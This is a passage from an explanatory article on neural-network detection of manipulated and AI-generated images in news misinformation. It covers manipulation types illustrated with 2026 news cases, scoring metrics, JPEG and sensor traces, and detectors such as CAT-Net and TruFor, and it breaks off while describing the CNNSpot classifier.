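# Deep-learning detection of manipulated images and video in news and misinformation

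## What detectors are asked to find and how their answers are scored

Manipulated media are images or videos whose content someone changed after capture, or that a model generated in whole or in part. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of computer science that deals with extracting information from pictures, have worked on detecting them for about two decades. Current methods rely mostly on neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that researchers tune on large collections of authentic and altered items. Older detectors relied on flaws that researchers had picked out by hand. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to 2019, when large public datasets began to appear. Before that, researchers had no agreed test for comparing methods directly.

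The popular term for manipulated images and video is "deepfake", which came from a Reddit forum for face-swapped pornography in November 2017, but it poorly describes the manipulations that appear in the news. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. About 95% of the papers covered transferring one person's identity onto another, while only 9% covered changes that keep a person's identity and 6% covered entirely invented people. All three categories concern people, so they exclude manipulations such as an altered street scene or an added missile.

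### Eight kinds of manipulation

Splicing means pasting a region of one image into another. During the Paris protests of October 2026, a picture circulated of a woman with a "Refugees welcome here" sign in front of a looted shop. The woman came from a 2016 photograph of London, according to *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) by the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Lead Stories calls the picture both a composite and AI-altered, so an AI model probably did the pasting.

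Copy-move is the same operation within a single image. Someone copies a region and pastes it elsewhere to hide or duplicate something. The usual example is a photograph of four missiles in the air, published in 2008 by the news site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Associated Press later released a near-identical picture with three missiles in the air and one still on its vehicle where the fourth had been. In Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?*, the forensics researcher Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, called the four-missile version almost certainly doctored but did not conclude that the fourth missile was simply cloned. The smoke plumes under two of the missiles look alike, but their pixels do not line up. JPEG compression could explain the mismatch, but so could someone splicing in a photograph of a separate launch.

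Removal takes something out of the picture and fills the gap. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted a photograph of himself greeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, from which both first ladies appear to be missing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*. The image also seems to contain a face swap, the replacement of one person's face with another's. The entertainment site Comic Sands reported in *Trump Dragged After Sharing Photo With MAGA Official's Face Seemingly Edited* (2026) that the face of Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, had come to resemble that of Natalie Harp, a Trump aide. In *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, Madsen (2026) compared the post with the genuine photograph for the Danish newspaper B.T. and pointed to several details that do not match reality.

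Inpainting fills a chosen region with content generated by a model. It was likely used on a picture of Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, in which a microphone casts a moustache-shaped shadow on her upper lip. Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) points out that the 2016 original has the microphone but no shadow. An inpainting tool can make that edit in seconds, but a person could also paint the shadow by hand in ordinary photo software, and the finished picture may not show which method was used.

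Instruction-based editing lets a user change an image by telling a model in words what to change, without selecting a region. An instruction such as "Make the official much taller" could have produced a picture from November 2026 in which a Chinese official towers over Vladimir Putin. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Huge Height Difference Between Vladimir Putin And Chinese Official* (2026) classes the picture as AI-altered. The original, from the Kremlin, shows a smaller difference in height.

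An expression change alters a person's facial expression but keeps their identity. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes Levy Armstrong's expression in it as neutral. About half an hour later, according to the timeline in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the White House posted a version in which she was weeping. The news site Blavity noted that her skin was also darker in that version.

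A fully generated image has no underlying photograph. After the Paris protests of 17 October 2026, many people shared a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly robbed of their clothes by rioters. AI detection tools marked it as synthetic, according to Theodosiou (2026), *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*.

### Altered, false, and false because altered

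A detector of manipulated media addresses only whether an image or video was altered. It does not determine whether the claim made with the file is false, or whether the alteration is what makes the claim false. People tend to confuse these three questions.

Whether an image has been edited does not determine whether it misleads. A photographer might crop some empty sky out of a picture of a flooded street and caption it with the correct street and day. The file differs from what the camera recorded, but it misleads nobody. Cropping the empty half out of a picture of a half-empty rally and captioning it "packed square" does mislead, even though every remaining pixel is as the camera recorded it.

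The opposite case is a genuine recording presented with false claims. *Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of airport footage under a headline about a bomb attack in Brussels. The footage was real, but it came from a Moscow airport a few years earlier. A perfect detector of alterations would correctly classify it as unaltered.

One way to test whether an alteration caused a falsehood is to pair the original image with the same words. With Noem's version of the arrest photograph, nothing suggests that Levy Armstrong wept, so the edit caused that falsehood. The White House text also accused her of "orchestrating church riots", but the truth of that accusation does not depend on the image. In the case of the Paris composite, the caption would still be false with the untouched London photograph. The edit added the looted shop, which made the false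 caption easier to believe.

The picture of the elderly couple is also awkward because the robbery it shows is unconfirmed, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026). The image is certainly not a photograph of the robbery, but the robbery may still have happened.

| Item | Altered or generated? | Claim false? | Did the alteration cause the falsehood? |
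|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photo, sky cropped, correct caption | Yes, trivially | No | There is none |
| Moscow footage under a Brussels headline | No | Yes | No, the headline did |
| Levy Armstrong weeping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refugee sign in front of a Paris shop | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Robbed elderly couple | Yes, generated | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

The answers matter to a detector's designer because they determine where to look for evidence. Braun and colleagues observe that reused footage carries no marks of tampering, but something in it will not fit the claim because it was not made for that claim. Edited or generated footage can match the claim exactly, in which case the evidence is in the traces, the statistical marks that cameras, file formats, editing tools and generators leave in pixels. Staged footage may offer neither kind of evidence. Their example is people with metal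 objects stuck to their arms, supposedly the effect of a magnetic vaccine. A camera did record the scene, so any sign of deception has to be in the scene itself.

### Four tasks and one way of training

Detection means deciding whether an item was manipulated, and the output is usually one number per item. Localisation marks which part was manipulated. For a still image, the output is a mask, which labels each pixel as altered or not, or a rectangle around the region. For a video, it may be a stretch of time. Localisation assumes that an edit has an edge, but that edge may not be clean. A correct mask for the Levy Armstrong picture should probably cover all the skin that changed colour as well as the tears.

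Naming the type of manipulation can be difficult. Farid was close to certain that the missile photograph had been manipulated, but he was undecided between copy-move and splicing. Trump's arrival photograph apparently contains both a removal and a face swap, so a system that allows only one label per image must get it partly wrong. Deng and colleagues list two related tasks, which are attribution, or identifying where a forgery came from, and predicting the sequence of edits applied to an image.

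Some detectors check an image against the text published with it. For this task, *From Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (Liu, Tao and Zhou, 2025) describes a full training example as the image and text, a label for whether each is manipulated, the position of the altered region, the altered words, and an overall verdict. This scheme is for pairs in which someone has tampered with the image, the text or both. A related line of research deals with out-of-context images, which are genuine pictures with captions about something else.

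Training differs little from task to task. Researchers collect examples with known answers, run them through the network, and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the right answer. They then search for the adjustable weights θ that minimize the average of *L*(*F*θ(*X*), *Y*), where *L* is the loss, *F* the network, *X* an item and *Y* its label.

A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the network gives a manipulated photograph a 0.9 probability of being manipulated, the loss is 0.11, compared with 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. An algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. For localisation, the label is a mask and the loss is summed over pixels, so the trained network produces a score for every pixel.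 A cut-off, often 0.5, turns those scores into a yes-or-no mask.

A detector's score measures how closely an item resembles the altered examples in its training set. It reflects whether a news claim is true only if the training labels mark claims as true or false.

### Scoring whole images

Evaluation starts from four counts. True positives are manipulated items that the detector flags, and false negatives are the ones it misses. False positives are authentic items it flags, and true negatives are authentic items it does not flag.

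Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector gets right. It is the easiest measure to understand and also the easiest to be fooled by. If 5 images in 100 are manipulated, a program that passes everything is 95% accurate. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are manipulated, and recall is the share of manipulated items that the detector flags. Someone can always buy one at the expense of the other by moving the cut-off, which is why papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

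F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

These measures all depend on a cut-off, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of authentic items that a detector labels as manipulated, as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated item scores above a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every manipulated item scores above every authentic one.

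Suppose a detector gives two manipulated images scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two authentic ones 0.8 and 0.1. The manipulated image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a manipulated and an authentic image, so the AUC is 0.75. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector catches both manipulated images and raises one false alarm. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.75 because the order would be the same, but the detector would flag nothing at that cut-off. A high AUC therefore means that a good cut-off exists for the test collection, but it doesn't show what that cut-off is, and a different collection may need a different one.

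Equal error rate, taken from the same curve, is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector wrongly flags the same share of authentic items as it misses among manipulated ones. Lower is better. The measure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a newsroom about to accuse someone of faking a picture may well consider a false alarm worse than a miss.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each manipulated item when items are ranked from highest score to lowest. In the four-image example, the precision is 1 at the first fake and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision values for each category. Liu, Tao and Zhou list it for tasks in which an item can carry several labels, as Trump's photograph would.

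### Scoring a mask

The same counts work for localisation, with pixels in place of images. Researchers also use intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover.

Suppose someone edits a 20-by-20 square in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, altering 400 of its 10,000 pixels. A detector marks a square of the same size, but 10 pixels too far to the right. Half of the marked square, 200 pixels, overlaps the edit. The other 200 pixels are false positives, and the detector misses 200 altered pixels on the left. It correctly leaves the remaining 9,400 unmarked.

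Pixel accuracy is (200 + 9,400) / 10,000, or 96%. Precision and recall are both 200/400, so F1 is 0.5. The two squares together cover 600 pixels, so IoU is 200/600, or 0.33. The table compares this result with those for three other masks for the same image.

| Predicted mask | Pixel accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square shifted by 10 pixels | 96% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
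| Square shifted by 5 pixels | 98% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Nothing marked | 96% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entire image marked | 4% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A blank mask has the same pixel accuracy as the shifted square. Pixel accuracy is close to useless for small edits such as a moustache, and a paper that reports no other localisation metric gives readers very little information about how well its detector locates them.

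F1 and IoU always rank two predicted masks for the same image in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But F1 is higher whenever the match is partial, so an F1 from one paper can't be compared with an IoU from another without converting one of them. Some papers also report IoU₅₀ and IoU₇₅, the share of predictions whose IoU with the true mask is at least 0.5 or 0.75. For altered text, evaluators compute precision and recall over words.

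Neither F1 nor IoU works on an authentic image. Such an image has no altered pixels, so marking any pixel scores zero and a correct blank mask gives zero divided by zero. Average IoU over manipulated images alone does not measure how often the detector wrongly marks authentic ones, so a newsroom also needs the false-positive rate.

### How the surveys divide the field

Reviews of this literature organize it in different ways, and each way leaves something out. *Datasets, Clues and State-of-the-Arts for Multimedia Forensics* (Yadav and Vishwakarma, 2024) sorts methods by type of tampering, such as deepfake, splice and copy-move, and lists the clues that reveal each type. Its categories are the closest to the kinds of manipulation described above. However, it covers tampering, which excludes the Moscow footage, and it dates from January 2024, before the recent wave of instruction-based editors.

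Deng and colleagues sort defenses by what the defender does and when. Detection works on media already in circulation. Disruption adds small perturbations to a picture so that a generator given that picture produces visibly broken output. Authentication puts a watermark into generated media before release, for a decoder to find later. Google's SynthID is a system of this kind. When The Intercept checked the Levy Armstrong picture, Google's tool first indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI, then indicated the opposite in a later test. The survey includes 115 papers on detection, 26 on authentication and 23 on disruption. Because it starts from generated media, it excludes splices made by hand, and its list of detection tasks doesn't include comparing a picture with text.

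Liu, Tao and Zhou sort methods for faces by modality, separating those that use one kind of signal from those that combine pictures with sound or words. Theirs is the only one of the four surveys to cover tampering with picture and text together. Its restriction to faces is a serious limitation, because it excludes the missile and the looted shop. Even for faces, it has little material on text. Only one of the 23 public datasets in its overview, DGM4, pairs manipulated pictures with manipulated text.

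Braun and colleagues, who cover only video, classify misinformation by how it deceives. They screened more than 2,200 papers, kept 51, and identified eleven strategies in four groups: false evidence, deceptive argument, imitation of a trusted source, and appeals that bypass critical thinking. They excluded watermarking and tampering detectors because these "check for structural alteration rather than the veracity of the content", and kept only those deepfake papers that tied the fake to a misleading claim. Their main criticism of the 51 papers is that the datasets label each video only as real or fake, which hides which strategy a detector is responding to.

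## Locating an edited region by the traces it leaves

A journalist checking a suspicious photograph often has no original to compare it with. Most localisation networks therefore search that file alone for a region whose pixels have a different history from those around it.

### What an edit disturbs

The stages of taking a digital photograph leave marks in the image, as Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*. The lens slightly distorts the scene. A mosaic of colour filters lets each sensor element record only red, green or blue light, so the camera's software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Small manufacturing flaws make some elements respond more strongly than others. The software then adjusts colour and brightness and usually saves the picture as a JPEG, a format that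 divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each. These steps leave statistical regularities across the whole frame that are not visible at normal size.

A local edit interrupts the traces that a camera and JPEG compression leave across a photograph. Suppose an editor had made the refugee-sign composite by hand, cutting the woman out of the London photograph and pasting her in front of the Paris shop. Her pixels would come from a different sensor, lens and JPEG file than the rest of the picture. If the editor enlarged her to fit the street, the software would calculate new pixels by averaging between old ones. This process, called resampling, makes neighbouring pixels more alike than elsewhere in the picture. The 8-by-8 pixel blocks left by JPEG compression of the London photograph would probably not line up with those of the Paris photograph. Softening her outline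 would also mix the two photographs along a thin border that matches neither.

Different edits disturb different traces. A copy-move edit duplicates part of the same photograph, so it adds no foreign noise. For this reason, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Image Manipulation Detection by Multi-View Multi-Scale Supervision*, consider noise-based methods ineffective against it. However, the copied region's JPEG grid will usually be misaligned with the grid of the rest of the image.

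### From pixels to a mask

The content of a picture is far stronger than these traces, so a typical network starts by subtracting it. The simplest way is to predict each pixel from its two neighbours and keep the error:

residual = pixel − (left neighbour + right neighbour) / 2

In a smooth patch of sky with brightness values of 100, 102 and 104, the middle pixel equals the average of its neighbors, so its residual is 102 − 102 = 0 and the filter removes the gradient. If sensor noise changes the middle value to 105, the residual is 3. The filter leaves mostly noise, along with sharp edges. If the pasted woman came from a noisy photograph taken in poor light, her residuals might vary between −6 and 6 while those of the street behind her stayed between −2 and 2.

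Real detectors use larger versions of this filter. In *Learning Rich Features for Image Manipulation Detection*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2018) took their filters from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Steganalysis had a standard set of 30 filters, called the steganalysis rich model, and the team found that three worked about as well as all 30. Other networks learn the filter weights during training, under a constraint that keeps each filter's output a prediction error.

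Residuals also leave out useful evidence, such as unnaturally high contrast along the outline of a pasted figure. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran two networks, one on the colour image and one on its residuals. Each network outputs a coarse grid, and each cell holds many numbers, called features, that describe one patch of the image.

The next step is to fuse the two grids. The easiest method is to join the two lists of features for each cell. Zhou and colleagues instead multiplied every colour feature by every residual feature, which gives a large result where both are strong in the same place. They tested this on pictures into which a program had pasted objects from other photographs. The colour network alone had an average precision of 0.445, the residual network 0.461, and the two together 0.627, so each network evidently captured information that the other missed.

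This early system drew rectangles around suspicious regions. Later networks end in a decoder, which enlarges the coarse grid back to the size of the image and gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1.

Training a decoder on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss described earlier, runs into the problem that most pixels are authentic. Take again the image of 10,000 pixels with 400 altered ones. A useless network that scores every pixel 0.04 has an average cross-entropy of only 0.17, compared with 0.69 for one that scores every pixel 0.5. Many networks therefore add an overlap loss, usually the Dice loss:

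Dice loss = 1 − 2 × Σ(score × label) / (Σ score² + Σ label²)

The sums in the Dice loss run over all pixels, with a label of 1 for altered pixels and 0 for the rest. For a mask of only ones and zeros, the loss equals 1 minus F1. The useless network has a Dice loss of 0.92, so training can't settle there. In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.3 and Dice 0.7, and counted errors on altered pixels five times as heavily as errors on authentic ones. When training included degraded pictures, adding Dice raised their F1 on resized and recompressed images from 0.58 to 0.77.

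### Two rounds of JPEG compression

JPEG compression leaves a trace that simple noise filters don't capture well. For each 8-by-8 block of pixels, the software calculates 64 numbers, called coefficients, which describe how strongly brightness varies across the block at different frequencies. It divides each coefficient by a fixed step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When the file is opened, the software multiplies each stored number by its step, so every coefficient is now a multiple of its step.

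Suppose a camera saves one of these coefficients in steps of 5, and an editor later saves the altered picture in steps of 3.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the camera's compression | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Value after the second compression | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

Compressing values in steps of 3 rounds them to multiples of 3. If the values were first compressed in steps of 5, they are already multiples of 5, and none of those rounds to 3, 12, 18 or 27. A histogram of the values therefore has empty bins at those four points, whereas a single compression in steps of 3 would have produced values there.

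In a spliced picture, only the untouched background has these gaps, because the camera and then the editor compressed it on the same grid. The pasted region may also have been compressed before, but Kwon and colleagues put the chance that its old grid lines up with the new one at 1 in 64. When the grids don't line up, the earlier rounding no longer shows in the new coefficients, and the region's histogram looks like that of a picture compressed once, with the bins at 3 and 12 filled. A block with many values in those bins was probably pasted in. The whole picture's histogram doesn't show this directly, because it combines both regions.

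The gaps depend on both steps. If the second step is a multiple of the first, such as 10 after 5, the formula that Kwon and colleagues use predicts no periodic pattern. Cameras and editing programs also round in slightly different ways, so real histograms are messier than the example.

Kwon and colleagues built CAT-Net (Compression Artifact Tracing Network) to learn such patterns while keeping their location, which a histogram loses because it counts values over a whole patch. CAT-Net makes 21 maps of ones and zeros, one for each stored whole number from 0 to 20, ignoring the sign and treating anything larger as 20. In the example, a coefficient of 12 in steps of 3 is stored as 4, so it puts a 1 in the map for 4. Averaging that map over any area gives one bar of the area's histogram. The network's first filters sample positions eight apart, so they compare only coefficients of the same frequency.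 The network also uses the table of steps from the file's header, and a second stream processes the colour image.

The team first trained the compression stream to distinguish JPEGs compressed once from those compressed twice, using about a million images and 1,120 quantization tables. It was right 93.9% of the time. General-purpose networks given ordinary pixels scored 54.1%, the score you would get by labeling every image as compressed once.

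### The main methods from 2018 to 2023

Huh, Liu and colleagues, in *Fighting Fake News* (2018), avoided the need for faked training pictures. They used EXIF data, the camera settings that a device writes into the file, to train classifiers on pairs of genuine photographs, with one classifier for each type of setting. Together, the classifiers estimate whether two patches of a picture could have come from the same imaging process. A splice appears as a group of patches that doesn't match the rest. Comparing every pair of patches takes a lot of computation, and the method works poorly when both regions come from the same camera, as in the copy-move forgeries of the GRIP dataset. Kwon and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.04 on GRIP, compared with 0.78 on spliced images from the Columbia dataset. All of Kwon's F1 scores take the better of the mask and its inverse, since it can be unclear which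 of two regions is the foreign one.

ManTra-Net, which Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan published in 2019, handles many types of edit. According to *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023), training began with a classifier for 385 fine-grained types of manipulation. The developers then discarded the classifier's final part and kept its features. A second network finds the picture's dominant feature and marks areas that differ enough from it. Kwon and colleagues attribute ManTra-Net's poor localisation on compressed images to the inclusion of JPEG compression among the 385 types. *Image Splicing Detection, Localization and Attribution* (2021) reports that ManTra-Net picked up visible flaws at the borders of spliced regions and did much worse on datasets without them.

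Chen and colleagues designed MVSS-Net (2021) to reduce false alarms. Earlier teams had mostly trained and tested on manipulated images alone. The Dice loss, like F1, is not useful on an authentic image, so MVSS-Net takes the highest pixel score as the score for the whole image and trains that score with cross-entropy on both authentic and manipulated images. It also adds a branch that learns to outline the edited region, and this branch accounts for 80% of the training loss. The follow-up paper by Dong, Chen and colleagues, *MVSS-Net* (2021), replaced the maximum with a learned method for computing the image's score from the mask.

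CAT-Net, also from 2021, did best where compression was the main evidence. On GRIP it had an F1 of 0.76, and the next-best of the ten other methods had 0.11. Its compression stream alone scored 0.66, and its colour stream alone scored 0.09. On CoMoFoD, a copy-move dataset whose original images had no initial compression, CAT-Net's F1 fell to 0.14, behind ManTra-Net's 0.19. News photographs that have never been compressed are rare, so the GRIP result is probably more relevant, provided nobody has heavily compressed the picture since the edit.

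TruFor replaced hand-made residual filters with a learned camera fingerprint, Noiseprint++. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on 24,757 genuine photographs from 1,475 camera models. Training makes the outputs for two patches more similar if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and less similar if any of these differ. The editing histories came from 512 combinations of resizing, compression and brightness or contrast changes. Given a new photograph, Noiseprint++ produces a pattern of the same size, in which a pasted region may appear as a break in the JPEG grid. A transformer, a type of network that weighs every part of its input against the others, combines this pattern with the colour image to produce an anomaly map.

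Because authentic photographs also contain unusual areas, TruFor produces a confidence map alongside its anomaly map. During training, the target for each pixel is the probability that the anomaly map assigned to the correct answer. For an anomaly score of 0.9, the target is 0.9 if the pixel was altered and 0.1 if it is authentic. This training makes the confidence map low where the anomaly map tends to be wrong. TruFor summarises both maps in eight numbers, such as the maximum and the mean, with more weight on reliable pixels. A small network then turns these numbers into one integrity score for the image.

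Guillaro and colleagues tested localisation on eight datasets covering splices, copy-move, face replacement and inpainting by a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, TruFor's average F1 was 0.70, against 0.60 for a later version of CAT-Net, 0.43 for MVSS-Net and 0.36 for ManTra-Net. The confidence map mattered more for verdicts on whole images. Across seven datasets, TruFor wrongly flagged 9% of authentic images, while CAT-Net flagged 58% and MVSS-Net 72%. However, TruFor missed 34% of manipulated images, while the other two missed about 12%. Tuning each detector's cut-off on the test data narrows the gap in accuracy, to 79% for TruFor and 73% for CAT-Net, but newsrooms don't have labelled test data for the images they need to check.

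Two 2023 papers differ on whether to use hand-made forensic filters. In *IML-ViT*, Ma, Du and colleagues used an ordinary vision transformer without them, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They kept the image at high resolution so that shrinking would not destroy the traces, and trained on edited regions of very different sizes with extra weight on their edges. *MMFusion* combined several forensic filters in one network, on the reasoning that each filter reveals different manipulations.

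### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fully Supervised Pixel Annotations*, found that marking an altered region pixel by pixel took about 23 minutes per image, while a rough scribble took 20 seconds. They trained a network on 5,737 scribbled images and compared it with older methods that they retrained on full pixel-by-pixel masks. On four datasets that had supplied training images or closely resembled them, the scribble-trained network had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.64 for TruFor. On five unfamiliar datasets, both scored much lower, at 0.43 and 0.27. The new network also had a different design, so the scribbles may not explain the whole gain.

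Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Webly-Supervised Image Manipulation Localization via Category-Aware Auto-Annotation*, collected handmade forgeries posted on the image site Imgur, along with the originals. Subtracting an original from its edited copy should reveal the edit, but recompression leaves small differences nearly everywhere. A network trained on such pairs cleans up the difference map. When the original supplied only a pasted object, a second network finds the object that the two pictures share. The team discarded masks of the edited region that had too many uncertain pixels and kept 246,212 images.

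They then trained their detector, Web-IML, with and without this material. Adding the web forgeries and subtle artificial edits to genuine photographs raised average IoU over seven datasets from 0.49 to 0.65. The largest gain, from 0.37 to 0.70, was on IMD2020, whose images also came from the internet. Adding large sets of machine-made forgeries from earlier projects lowered the average to between 0.38 and 0.45, so the type of forgery matters more than the number. The team removed pictures that appeared in the test sets, but the training and test forgeries may still resemble each other in style.

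A 2026 method uses pairs of originals and edits to teach a network what an editing trace is. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?*, argue that networks trained only on masks learn shortcuts from the subject matter, such as which objects forgers tend to paste. They assembled 52,074 authentic images and 232,520 edited versions, about 60% made by hand and the rest with AI tools. Training has two stages:

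1. One network processes two images, and the program subtracts one set of features from the other. From the difference, the network learns to predict whether the second image is an edit of the first. The counterexamples include two different edits of one photograph, and an authentic photograph paired with a harmlessly processed copy of itself.
2. The network becomes the starting point for an ordinary localisation model, which trains on masks and needs only a single image when in use.

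The comparison that best supports their argument used the same images unpaired, each labelled only as original or edited. This raised F1 on CASIA, a dataset related to the training data, from 0.74 to 0.85, but left the average on five other datasets at 0.53. Training on pairs raised that average to 0.59. The harmlessly processed copies also mattered, because leaving them out improved the CASIA score but lowered the scores on the other datasets.

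Liang and Sheng (2026), in *Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap*, combine frequency traces with information about objects. Their detector, FASA, splits the image into high and low frequencies at cut-offs learned in training. It also uses CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, whose features describe what each patch shows. FASA compares these features with two reference points learned in training, one for authentic patches and one for manipulated ones. Because this comparison can mark objects just because they are prominent, the frequency stream controls how much the comparison contributes to the final mask.

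The table gives average F1 at a cut-off of 0.5. The first two columns are from Liang and Sheng. The older datasets are CASIA, Columbia, Coverage and NIST16, and the diffusion edits come from five image generators, only one of which supplied training examples. The last two columns are from Zhu and colleagues, who used six datasets, two of which contain AI-made edits.

| Method | Four older datasets | Diffusion edits | Six datasets, usual training | Six datasets, after training on pairs |
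|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSS-Net | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| CAT-Net | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| TruFor | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| IML-ViT | 0.68 | 0.42 | not tested | not tested |
| FASA | 0.71 | 0.58 | not tested | not tested |

Training on pairs raised the F1 of every method Zhu and colleagues tried by 0.03 to 0.07. However, DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network with no forensic filters, had an F1 of 0.61 before any such training, about the same as TruFor had after it. FASA's scores on diffusion edits ranged from 0.81 on the generator in its training data to 0.24 on Flux.1, a newer one. CAT-Net and TruFor scored 0.08 and 0.12 on Flux.1. The fine statistics of a region made by a diffusion model match its surroundings well, which removes much of the evidence those two detectors rely on.

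### How the masks go wrong

Many failures are visible in the mask. Evidence is strongest at the border of an edit, so a detector may mark a thin outline and leave the middle blank. In the earlier example of a 20-by-20 square, marking only a border two pixels wide captures 144 of the 400 edited pixels, so IoU is 0.36 even though every marked pixel is correct. In Liang and Sheng's comparison pictures, older detectors often missed smoothly blended AI edits, and several recent ones marked large parts of cluttered but authentic backgrounds.

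Flat or saturated areas are difficult for a different reason. A dark or overexposed patch contains little sensor noise, so its residuals differ from the rest of the picture even when it is unedited. Guillaro and colleagues show other detectors falsely flagging saturated areas of authentic photographs. TruFor's confidence map suppresses many of these false alarms, but it can also suppress correct detections. In one of the team's failure cases, the anomaly map correctly marked a forged area, but the confidence map rated the mark as a likely false alarm, probably because the area was very uniform.

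These networks can correctly flag a region as edited when the edit is legitimate. A broadcaster's logo, a line of text or a blurred number plate replaces camera pixels with pixels from software, which is the difference the networks learn to mark. Local retouching can have the same effect. Qu and colleagues trained on artificial edits that included a slight overexposure of a single object, which they labelled as tampered. A photographer who brightens a face in shadow does something very similar. None of the evaluations above tests how often the networks flag logos, captions or permitted retouching, so their false-positive rates apply to untouched photographs and could be too low for pictures that a news desk has prepared for publication.

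Social networks resize and recompress uploaded pictures, and this damages the traces. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the noise in edited and authentic regions alike, and it moves the old JPEG grid. Saving the result as a JPEG with coarse rounding steps then removes small differences, since a step of 10 rounds every coefficient with a magnitude below 5 to zero.

Guillaro and colleagues measured the effect of resizing and recompression on 1,000 manipulated images they had made from photographs on the web. With the best cut-off for each image, TruFor's F1 was 0.98 on the original files, 0.94 after resizing, and 0.77 after resizing and recompression. The AUC of its integrity score fell from 0.996 to 0.74. The network's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.65 with only the camera fingerprint as input, and from 0.92 to 0.76 with only the colour image. Most of what TruFor still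 finds on a degraded copy therefore comes from the visible picture, and little comes from the camera fingerprint.

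## Telling generated images from photographs

A localisation network compares one part of a picture with the rest. This doesn't help with the picture of the elderly couple supposedly robbed in Paris, because a model generated the whole image, leaving no authentic region to compare against. Unless the generator embedded a watermark, a detector can only compare the file with what it learned in training. If it learned only the marks of particular generators, rather than what photographs have in common, it will probably classify images from a new generator as real.

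Most research covers two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained against a second network, which is trained to tell the GAN's images from photographs. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by removing noise in steps, starting from pure noise. Diffusion models largely replaced GANs for general pictures after 2021.

### Marks left by enlargement

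Generators usually work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it to full size, a step called up-sampling. Suppose a generator doubles the length of the row 10, 14, 12 by repeating each value. The row becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 12, 12, and the differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 0, −2, 0. Every other difference is zero. Later layers blur this pattern but often leave traces of it.

The Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, turns a regularly repeating pattern into isolated peaks at high frequencies. Deng and colleagues note that in photographs, by contrast, the waves weaken gradually from low to high frequencies.

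Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, compared the frequency spectra of images from several generators. They subtracted a blurred copy from each image to remove its content, averaged the results for 2,000 images per source, and took the Fourier transform. The spectra for two GANs, StarGAN and CycleGAN, showed a distinct repeating pattern that was absent from the spectra for two diffusion models and for photographs.

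### Why a detector misses the next generator

CNNSpot, a classifier from 2020, was the standard detector when Ojha and colleagues did their work. Its developers trained every layer of a general-purpose vision network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from one GAN, ProGAN. They blurred and compressed some of the images so that the network would tolerate damaged files. It was reasonably accurate on images from other GANs, scoring 81% on CycleGAN and 79% on GauGAN.

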